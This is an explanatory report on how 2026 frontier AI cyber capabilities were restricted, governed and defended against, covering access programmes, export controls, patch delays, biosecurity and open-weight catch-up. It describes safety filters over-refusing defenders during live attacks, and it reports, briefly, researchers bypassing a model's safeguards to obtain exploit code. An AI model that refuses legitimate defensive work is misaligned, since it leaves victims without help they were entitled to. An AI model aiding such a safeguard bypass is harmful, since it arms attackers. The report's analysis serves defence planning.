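The choice of partners extends the benefit of each repair to more people. If Microsoft finds and fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that installs the fix is protected from that flaw without having access to Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity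 agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Even so, most defenders were outside the programme. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, the programme's roughly 200 members made up at most one in a thousand of them. More access alone would not have been enough, because repairs were lagging behind discoveries. The Atlantic Council noted that, by mid-June, Anthropic's public record showed repairs for only 97 of the 1,596 open-source flaws the company had reported.

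Such a programme also gives a private company power over whose systems become safer first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations spending two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body with members from government and business might eventually be a better home for large projects of this kind.

### One model in two forms

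On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 became generally available with strong safeguards, while a small number of Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. This let Anthropic sell the model for ordinary work without offering everyone its most dangerous capabilities.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of a dangerous cyber task. If a classifier detects such a task, it blocks Fable 5 from answering. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that in most such cases the less powerful Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

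Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin and says it is much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin catches more disguised requests from attackers but also blocks more legitimate work.

Even an accurate classifier can block many honest users. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the classifier blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, or about 101 harmless requests for each harmful one. It would block a larger share of harmless requests from security professionals, because their normal work resembles an attack.

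A week before the launch, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for the general release of Mythos-level capabilities and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. On launch day, its research product head, Dianne Penn, told Fortune that the company had become more confident in its safeguards. This quick change made independent testing more important, because customers and governments had little time to check the company's judgment. It doesn't prove that the safeguards were weak, since Anthropic had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch.

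OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them more capable cyber tools, through programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. It at first reserved the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. As with Anthropic's pair, an attacker has to either defeat the safeguards on an ordinary account or pass the vetting to get the full functions.

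In August 2026, Anthropic began offering some defenders the results of Mythos 5 without letting them give it instructions. Customers on its Enterprise plans can have the model scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but they can't ask the model to build an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way and $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

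This arrangement could reach many more defenders than individual vetting, because a hospital can use a security company's product without applying to Anthropic. It is less suitable for specialists who are investigating an unfamiliar attack and can't predict what they will need to ask. Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program for these specialists on 6 October. Security teams can now apply for one of three tiers of access that block fewer requests, and existing Glasswing members move into a tier called Specialized Access.

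### The export-control directive of June 2026

The US government imposed a much stricter limit on access on 12 June, three days after the launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied anywhere in the world and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

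The letter took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

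Anthropic replied that the researchers had not accessed any ability unique to a Mythos-level model. In its tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the marginal risk of that failure was close to zero. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and matching one demonstration doesn't rule out that someone could get more out of Fable 5. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

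The order's legal basis was unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces it to a law that permits interim controls on emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the regulation to cover every foreigner in every country. The Commerce Department also treated online access to a model as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software did not count as an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

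Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) criticised the government for not publishing the order, and urged it to explain the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other developers might face the same restrictions. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had told a congressional committee that there was no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one.

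On 26 June, the government exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, and Lutnick confirmed that exports no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 initially returned only for a set of US organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over its other partners.

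Anthropic's commitments replaced the licence requirement. The company agreed to look for security risks in the models and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.

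Anthropic trained another classifier, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report in more than 99 per cent of cases, but which also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming and debugging. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would measure how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could use it in a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same.

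Such a scale might have led to a narrower response in June. The order interrupted work by the defenders who were supposed to use Mythos 5 before attackers had anything similar. Even the partners who regained access first went 14 days without it, about 7 to 11 per cent of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured. They could still use older models, so they did not lose all of that time. But the government could have allowed vetted defenders to use Mythos 5 from the start, as it did two weeks later.

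### When safeguards block defenders

Safeguards can also block defenders' work during an attack. In October 2026, the software company OpenCode reported that attackers had targeted it continuously for 48 hours. Its staff used frontier models to defend the company until the models' safety filters started refusing their requests. OpenCode had applied to OpenAI's access programme before the attack and happened to be accepted during it.

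Hugging Face had a similar experience in July when it investigated an attack on its own systems. Closed models refused to help, so the company used an open-weight model. Restricting open releases would therefore also hurt defenders, unless closed developers could approve them for access quickly enough that they didn't need an open-weight fallback.

These refusals are hard to avoid when a filter has only the request to assess. A defender who needs to know what malicious code does may use the same words as a criminal who wants to improve it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse, but it also lacks the context to recognise legitimate work. Vetting supplies part of that context by establishing who is asking and which systems they are responsible for.

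Better classifiers could reduce the problem, and Anthropic expects Fable 5 to block fewer harmless requests as testing continues, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But no classifier can tell two identical requests apart, so faster verification would do more for a company in OpenCode's position. A two-week check would not help during a two-day attack, so developers would need to approve likely victims for access in advance or keep staff available to decide within hours.

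Dagher and Xiao, two students at Yale Law School, propose a government emergency line in an article published by Mint. An American organisation under attack could call it and receive temporary, monitored access to AI models without the usual filters, perhaps for 72 hours. The government could confirm who was calling, and lying to it would be a federal crime. They compare the idea to an existing programme that gives emergency services priority on telephone networks.

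The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already has some of the necessary information. Dagher and Xiao report that it has warned organisations of attacks on them more than 4,300 times since late 2022, sometimes before the victims knew. An emergency service could probably handle that rate of about three warnings a day. CISA can also identify the nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organisations that have joined its free scanning service.

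But 7,800 organisations are less than 4 per cent of the 200,000 or more that may need advanced tools, and they may not include a small software company like OpenCode. The threat of prosecution is also unlikely to deter a criminal abroad who impersonates an American company. Checking identities before an emergency would address much of this problem, and access could be withheld until an attack began. Seventy-two hours of access would have been enough for the attack on OpenCode, but a hospital might need weeks to rebuild its systems.

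The case for emergency access gets stronger as open-weight models improve, because an impostor who gets through gains less, while a refusal still harms a real victim just as much.

### The least restrictive developer sets the date

A developer can secure its weights and vet every user without controlling when the capability spreads. Number the developers able to build a comparable model from 1 to n. Let Pᵢ be the month in which developer i publishes its weights, counted from the capability's first appearance, and let T be the month in which stolen weights become generally available. If nobody can reproduce the capability more cheaply before then, the lag is the smallest of these numbers:

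**L = min(P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, T)**

Suppose developer A is the first to have a capability and never publishes it. Developer B publishes a comparable model in month 8, and developer C does so in month 9. The lag, L, is eight months. A's restraint matters because L would have been zero if A had published at once. But if B agrees to wait until month 14, L rises only to nine months, because C still publishes in month 9. B's restraint adds more than a month only if C also waits.

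When Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June 2026, it similarly predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. A hosted model with weak safeguards could help attackers even before anyone published comparable weights.

The June directive could not extend L in this sense, because Anthropic had no plans to publish the weights of either model. At most, it could reduce misuse through Anthropic's own service. Anthropic has since called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would affect more of the terms in the formula. A US law would still not cover foreign developers, whose open-weight models may determine L.

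The same formula limits what extra weight security can achieve. If B publishes in month 8, preventing a theft in month 3 gains five months, but preventing one in month 10 gains nothing for that capability. RAND warned that some SL5 measures could take years to build. A developer should still start on them because they would protect later models, but they can't be ready in time for a capability that others will publish within a year.

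Restriction also becomes less valuable as the first open release approaches. In the example, refusing access to a water company's security team in month 1 may keep the capability from an impostor for seven months, but refusing it in month 7 may do so for only one month. The developer should therefore admit more defenders as time passes, as Anthropic did between April and October. But it can't know when the open release will come, and if it waits until then to admit the water company, the company gets no head start.

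## Hardening society against what is already available

Restricting the best models gives defenders a few months, and whether that is enough depends on the adaptation time, A. Besides the technical work of building a defence, A includes the time needed to agree on it, pay for it and deploy it everywhere an attacker might strike. If these steps happen one after another, A is the sum of their durations, so it depends mostly on the slowest steps.

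### Where society can interrupt an attack

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages, while adaptation acts on the last three and does not change which capabilities exist or who has them.

In one of their examples, a criminal uses a model to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to fool particular people, and sends them to staff at an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's systems and reaches sensitive documents. The impact comes later, when a foreign state buys the documents and uses them to copy a weapon or learn its weaknesses, and people die as a result.

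Society can make the attempt harder or riskier, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. The company could hide its employees' names and contact details, and governments could make punishment more likely. Defence reduces the chance that the emails work once they arrive. The company could train its staff, flag suspicious messages and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, each with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. The company could keep false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer, and governments could discourage people with unwritten knowledge of the weapon from working for the foreign state.

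Remedies also take time to prepare, and some must be in place before an attack. Decoy documents, for example, have to be on the servers before a thief breaks in. A company could introduce a second approval within days, while an agreement to prosecute criminals abroad may take years, so it makes sense to start with quick measures that stop part of the harm.

Several imperfect measures can together provide strong protection. Suppose that a filter stops 90 per cent of a criminal's emails, staff recognise 80 per cent of the rest, and an approval rule defeats 75 per cent of the remaining attempts. Then only 5 in 1,000 emails succeed (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005). But a model that lets the criminal send ten times as many emails cancels the filter's benefit. The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, and a very well-written email may get past both the filter and the staff.

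Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses a risk, does the same for possible responses, then implements the best ones and measures whether they work. They define resilience as the capacity to keep going through this cycle. Starting the cycle early lengthens the forecast lead, F, while choosing and carrying out the response takes up A.

Known remedies often go unused. Too few people may understand them, institutions may lack money or skills, and countries may fail to coordinate. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a success. Deaths began to fall around 1970 as seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving took effect, even though the number of vehicles kept growing. The example suggests that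 societies can adapt, but perhaps slowly, because cars had been common for decades before deaths began to fall.

### How a software flaw gets repaired

After someone finds a software flaw, a specialist has to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is, a step called triage. The maintainers then write and release a fix, which every user has to install. Anthropic (2026) publishes a count showing how far the flaws its models found in open-source software have moved through this process.

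| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 without outside review | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws, and maintainers had fixed about one in eight of those Anthropic reported. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Its count of fixes may be too low, because maintainers do not always announce them.

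These figures are disputed. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to check its data. These objections cast doubt on how many serious flaws the models have found, but on either count repairs are far behind discoveries. False and duplicate reports slow repairs further because maintainers spend time on them.

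Anthropic reported in May 2026 that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so this average probably leaves out the hardest cases and the longest waits. Some maintainers, who had other reports to deal with as well, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The team behind the encryption software OpenSSL received about 70 security messages a month by August, up from around nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026).

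A security fix creates a new danger because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching users' machines. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, measured part of this gap for 18 fixes to the component of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so anyone could read these fixes before users received them. The median wait for the release was 19 days.

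Claude Mythos Preview took just under an hour to turn the first of these fixes into a working exploit, and about 12 hours to produce eight exploits. Attackers used to need much longer. The 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. Xiao and colleagues tested only the browser's JavaScript component, and a real attacker would still have to reach victims and avoid detection. But defenders no longer have weeks to release and install a fix while attackers write an exploit.

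Mozilla has since moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor releases. If fixes are finished at a steady rate, this cuts the average wait for the next release from about 15 days to three or four. That helps a lot against a human attacker who needs weeks, but it still leaves ample time for an attacker who needs only an hour. To close the gap completely, Mozilla would have to keep each fix private until its release, which conflicts with developing the browser in the open.

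### Getting the repair installed

Firefox downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. In organisations that use Microsoft's Autopatch service, an update typically takes seven days to reach 90 per cent of enrolled computers, and a forced restart follows on day 11. Most organisations are much slower. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that the median time to fully install a fix had risen from 32 days to 43. They had fully dealt with only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. CPO Magazine (2026) points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, so these delays were growing before the models of 2026 added to the workload.

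Part of the delay comes from testing, since a fix can make a program reject data it used to accept, or force the owner to update several other programs. The security company Tuskira estimates that testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages and longer for equipment with built-in software. It estimates that the whole process, from the private report of a flaw to a company installing the fix, takes three to five months, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). Tuskira sells security products and based the estimate on how the process works, not on a sample of completed repairs. If the estimate is roughly right, fixing a flaw reported on the day a capability first appears would take up most of the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured.

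Testing updates also protects against attacks on the update process. In December 2024, attackers inserted malicious code into new releases of the image-recognition software Ultralytics, so anyone who installed those releases immediately was worse off. Organisations therefore can't safely install every update as soon as it is released.

Even a simple fix can be very expensive to install. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, reports an IBM and Red Hat estimate for a hypothetical flaw in a component that many Java programs use to exchange data. The flaw would affect 285,000 of three million programs. Repairing each one separately would take engineers 5.7 million hours and cost $712.5 million, or 20 hours and $2,500 per program.

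Another study that Kumari cites puts the half-life of flaws in such borrowed components at 358 days, so half are still unrepaired after almost a year. If organisations repaired them at a constant rate, about 75 per cent would remain after 150 days (0.5^(150/358)).

### Why finding flaws faster does not shorten A

Suppose a flaw takes 30 days to find and 14 to repair, and the fix takes 19 days to release and 43 to install, for a total of 106 days. The last three figures come from different kinds of software and are only illustrative. A model that finds the flaw in one day reduces the total to 77 days. A better model can't shorten the wait further unless repair, release or installation also becomes faster.

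Finding flaws faster can lengthen the wait for a repair. If a project can repair five flaws a week and has 100 waiting, the next one reported will wait 20 weeks. If a model adds another 100 reports, the wait rises to 40 weeks. Maintainers can shorten it for the most important flaws by repairing those first, but identifying them also takes time.

By Anthropic's count, the queue of reported flaws without a known repair grew from 1,499 in mid-June 2026 to 4,458 by 2 November. Maintainers did speed up, repairing one flaw for every 6.6 new reports in that period, compared with one for every 16.5 before. But many of the later reports had not gone through outside review, so some of the 4,458 may need no repair. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* predicts that efforts that only find and disclose flaws are likely to fail if they ignore the projects'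 capacity to respond.

More fixes also mean more work for the people who install them. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in November 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Every published fix protects the organisations that have installed it but shows attackers how to target those that have not. A hospital that installs updates every three months may therefore be in more danger after a burst of discoveries than before.

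Finding flaws still matters, because nobody can fix an unknown flaw and an attacker might find it first. Several times, the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen AI tools find a flaw that a different researcher then found independently. They now plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up.

Other changes address the slow steps directly. Anthropic's disclosure policy is to include a proposed fix with a report when its tools can produce one, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. Organisations can also focus on the most urgent flaws. Of roughly 95,000 flaws publicly catalogued in 2026, only about 200 had been added to the US government's list of those that attackers use. But that list includes only flaws whose use in attacks has already been noticed, and the number could rise to thousands if exploits took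 almost no effort to write.

An authority can also set a deadline for repairs. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to repair an OpenSSH flaw that attackers were using in November 2026. Such a deadline shortens A for agencies that have the staff to comply, but it won't help a hospital whose supplier has no fix ready.

Some protections don't depend on any particular fix arriving in time. They include requiring a second proof of identity at login, keeping detailed records of activity, and separating important machines from the rest of a network. Developers can also rewrite critical programs in languages such as Rust, which prevent many common memory errors. Rewriting old software takes far longer than repairing one flaw, but it removes a whole class of flaws, including those that future models would have found.

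### Biological defences

Biological defences can act at the same three points. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is avoidance, because it keeps a dangerous ingredient from a would-be attacker. Masks can prevent infections. Surveillance, vaccines and drugs limit the damage once the first people fall ill.

Some companies that make DNA to order screen each order by comparing it with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends such screening worldwide. A single supplier that doesn't screen is enough for an attacker who knows about it, just as the least restrictive AI developer determines the lag. An attacker might also split an order between several companies or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory.

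Governments have been slow to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory. A 2024 US framework would have required researchers with federal funding to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, an executive order told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, which need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. Many large suppliers already use screening software, so they could probably comply with a law within months. Most of the time needed would go to passing the law and bringing in the remaining suppliers.

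Disease surveillance lets everyone else respond to an outbreak sooner. Health agencies can look for unusual illnesses in hospitals or for genetic traces of a pathogen in sewage. If infections double every four days, an agency that detects an outbreak 28 days sooner catches it seven doublings earlier, when there are 2⁷ = 128 times fewer infections. A few test sites can start within months, but a national network needs laboratories, trained staff and permanent funding, which may take years. The network also achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on its warnings.

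Well-fitting respirators work against almost any airborne pathogen, identified or not, so a government can buy them before it knows what the threat is. Once they are stockpiled locally, people can use them within days of a warning. Factories need months to expand production, so a country without a stockpile risks shortages like those seen worldwide in early 2020.

As with finding software flaws, designing vaccines faster does not necessarily mean faster protection. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a COVID-19 vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after trials in tens of thousands of people, and most of the world waited longer for doses. An AI system that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved only those few days. In 2021, the G7 countries endorsed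 a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. Even 100 days allows 25 doublings at the rate assumed above, so masks and other measures would have to slow the disease first.

Drugs that work against many viruses would avoid part of this delay, because companies could test and stockpile them in advance. But they take years to develop, and a company earns little from a drug stored for an attack that may never come. Pfizer's antiviral Paxlovid built on a compound designed against the 2003 SARS virus, but it received US authorisation in December 2021, almost two years after the SARS-CoV-2 genome was published.

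| Measure | Realistic time | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a serious flaw in open-source software | About two weeks of waiting in the better cases; months in a long queue | Maintainers |
| Release a fix for a browser | 19 days (median for the 18 Firefox fixes) | Developer |
| Install a fix throughout an organisation | 43 days (median before 2026) | Technical staff |
| Replace old industrial or medical equipment | Years | Operators, manufacturers, regulators |
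| Screen DNA orders | Months after a law takes effect | Legislators, DNA suppliers, makers of DNA machines |
| Build national disease surveillance | Months for test sites, years for a network | Health agencies |
| Supply respirators | Days from local stocks, months from new production | Governments, hospitals, factories |
| Develop a vaccine for a new disease | 11 months for COVID-19; the goal is 100 days | Companies, regulators, factories |
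| Develop a broad antiviral drug | Years | Companies, public funders |

The times without a named case are rough estimates. Judging by these times, spending before an attack seems to achieve different things in biosecurity and cybersecurity. A stock of respirators protects even against pathogens nobody has anticipated, whereas computer owners have to install a new fix for every new flaw. But a software company can send a fix to a million machines at almost no cost, while vaccinating a million people takes a million doses.

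### Can a better model defend against an older one?

Bernardi and colleagues suggest using the lead of frontier models for defence. If the best model finds and repairs flaws before a widely available one can exploit them, attackers would always be looking for flaws that no longer exist. Whether this works depends on more than the quality of the model. Take all the flaws that the attackers' model could find in a product, and let f be the share that the defenders' model also finds, r the share of those that maintainers repair in time, and i the share of machines that receive the repairs in time. The share of openings that defenders close is then

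**f × r × i**

A company that scans new code before releasing it can repair everything it finds, and every customer receives the repaired version, so r and i are both 1. If its model finds 95 per cent of the flaws, the company closes 95 per cent of the openings. If the product is already in use in hospitals, however, maintainers might repair only 60 per cent of the discovered flaws in time, and only 30 per cent of the machines might receive the repairs. Defenders using the same model would then close only 17 per cent of the openings. A model that found every flaw would raise this to 18 per cent, but installing repairs on twice as many machines would raise it to 34 per cent.

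The evidence for the favourable case comes mostly from organisations that control their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws for Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Companies using Anthropic's scanning tool with the generally available Claude Opus 4.7 repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says these companies were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software and did not have to wait for volunteers.

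The size of the lead is uncertain. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's result is evidence against this claim, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. The formula also oversimplifies the lead, because a weaker model sometimes finds a flaw that a stronger one misses.

Attackers can narrow the defenders' lead by using more computing power on each target, which is the inference gain that Goemans and colleagues describe. Defenders can do the same, but they have to protect all their code, while attackers can concentrate on a few promising parts. Only defenders with access to the better model have a lead, so the defence depends partly on the terms of vetted access.

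A better model helps least where the obstacle isn't technical knowledge. Industrial control systems and medical devices can often be updated only on fixed maintenance dates, and some accept software only from their manufacturer. If that manufacturer has closed, a model may write a correct fix that nobody can install. It can draft a hospital's funding application, but it can't approve the budget or close a ward while technicians replace the equipment. In biology, it may suggest a promising drug overnight, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver it.

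### Who pays

Much of the new money for software repair comes from companies that depend on open-source software. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Project Lightwell, which looks for flaws and distributes tested fixes, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). The security company Chainguard has promised $50 million and 100 engineers and wants to maintain important programs that nobody else looks after. Both efforts address steps that slow repairs, but the companies can choose which software and customers to help.

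The US government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July 2026 to coordinate the reporting and repair of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The White House said it would use "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it came with little new money. A central office could still save maintainers time by removing duplicate reports. In May, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, had complained that researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws, making the project's security mailing list almost unmanageable.

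Britain announced a larger public package on 24 October 2026, two days after governments and companies had taken websites offline because of flaws in the programming language PHP. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* gives the main sums:

| Recipient | Funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120 million | Testing and research on advanced models |
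| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Identifying biological threats |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Finding flaws in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| Surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Preparing for priority pathogens |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Using AI agents to strengthen cyber defences |

These sums total £415 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the biosecurity work. The credits can pay for analysis but not for laboratory staff or masks.

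AISI's share mostly helps lengthen F because, as The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* notes, the institute tests the most powerful models before release. AISI has also funded defensive research by others. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, AISI's first Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, offered £5 million for work that included protecting critical systems. Grants were for up to £200,000 each, enough for 25 projects at the maximum amount.

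Two pilot projects helped the British government find and fix over a thousand possible flaws in its own systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The government could order those repairs itself, as companies that scan their own code can. But the new vulnerability centre will also look for flaws in systems that belong to others, who will have to find the staff and money to repair them. A water company that learns of a flaw in a twenty-year-old pump controller, for example, will still need a budget for a new one. The £130 million for the centre and the Cyber Shield together is much less than the $712.5 million that IBM and Red Hat estimated for repairing one widespread flaw, although their figure covers far more than one country.

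## The 2026 test: from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The condition F + L ≥ A can be tested on one capability whose dates are known, the ability to build a complete working exploit without human help. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability was one of Anthropic's main reasons for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. The model could turn single flaws into building blocks and combine those into an attack that worked from start to finish.

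### How long the buffer lasted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks. During that time only chosen security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. If the hold lasted exactly two weeks, the weights became public on 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement, which makes L about 4.7 months. The hold accounted for 14 of those days, so L was about 11 per cent longer than it would have been if Z.ai had published the weights at launch.

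F was close to zero for most defenders, because the capability came earlier than past progress suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and puts Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Anyone extending that trend in March would have expected such a model around early November. The weights of GLM-5.3 came out about ten weeks before then, so a free model with similar skills was available before the trend predicted even the first closed one.

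Forecasts made after April were also too slow. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than three months later. Anthropic's forecast was not necessarily wrong, because it was about many companies, but defenders needed to know when the first company would publish such a model.

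Z.ai seems to have been surprised too, writing in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability developed "faster than we expected". The new model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, from June, and all its gains came from post-training. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit building, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent in two months, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. A regulator watching only for large new training runs would have had no warning of this increase.

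Accounts differ on how the ability arose. KrASIA describes it as a by-product of training for other purposes, whereas Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding flaws. The difference matters for F because a developer that trains a model on hacking tasks can expect it to get better at hacking and can warn people beforehand. If ordinary training in programming is enough, any developer of a good coding model could produce the same ability without expecting it.

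### How close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview

In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent), according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

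On Anthropic's test, which requires taking full control of what a program does next, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4 per cent of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent. Two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, never succeeded. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded either. These percentages are rough, because the test had only 100 tasks for GLM-5.3. A model that could solve 3 per cent of such tasks would still fail all 100 about one time in twenty.

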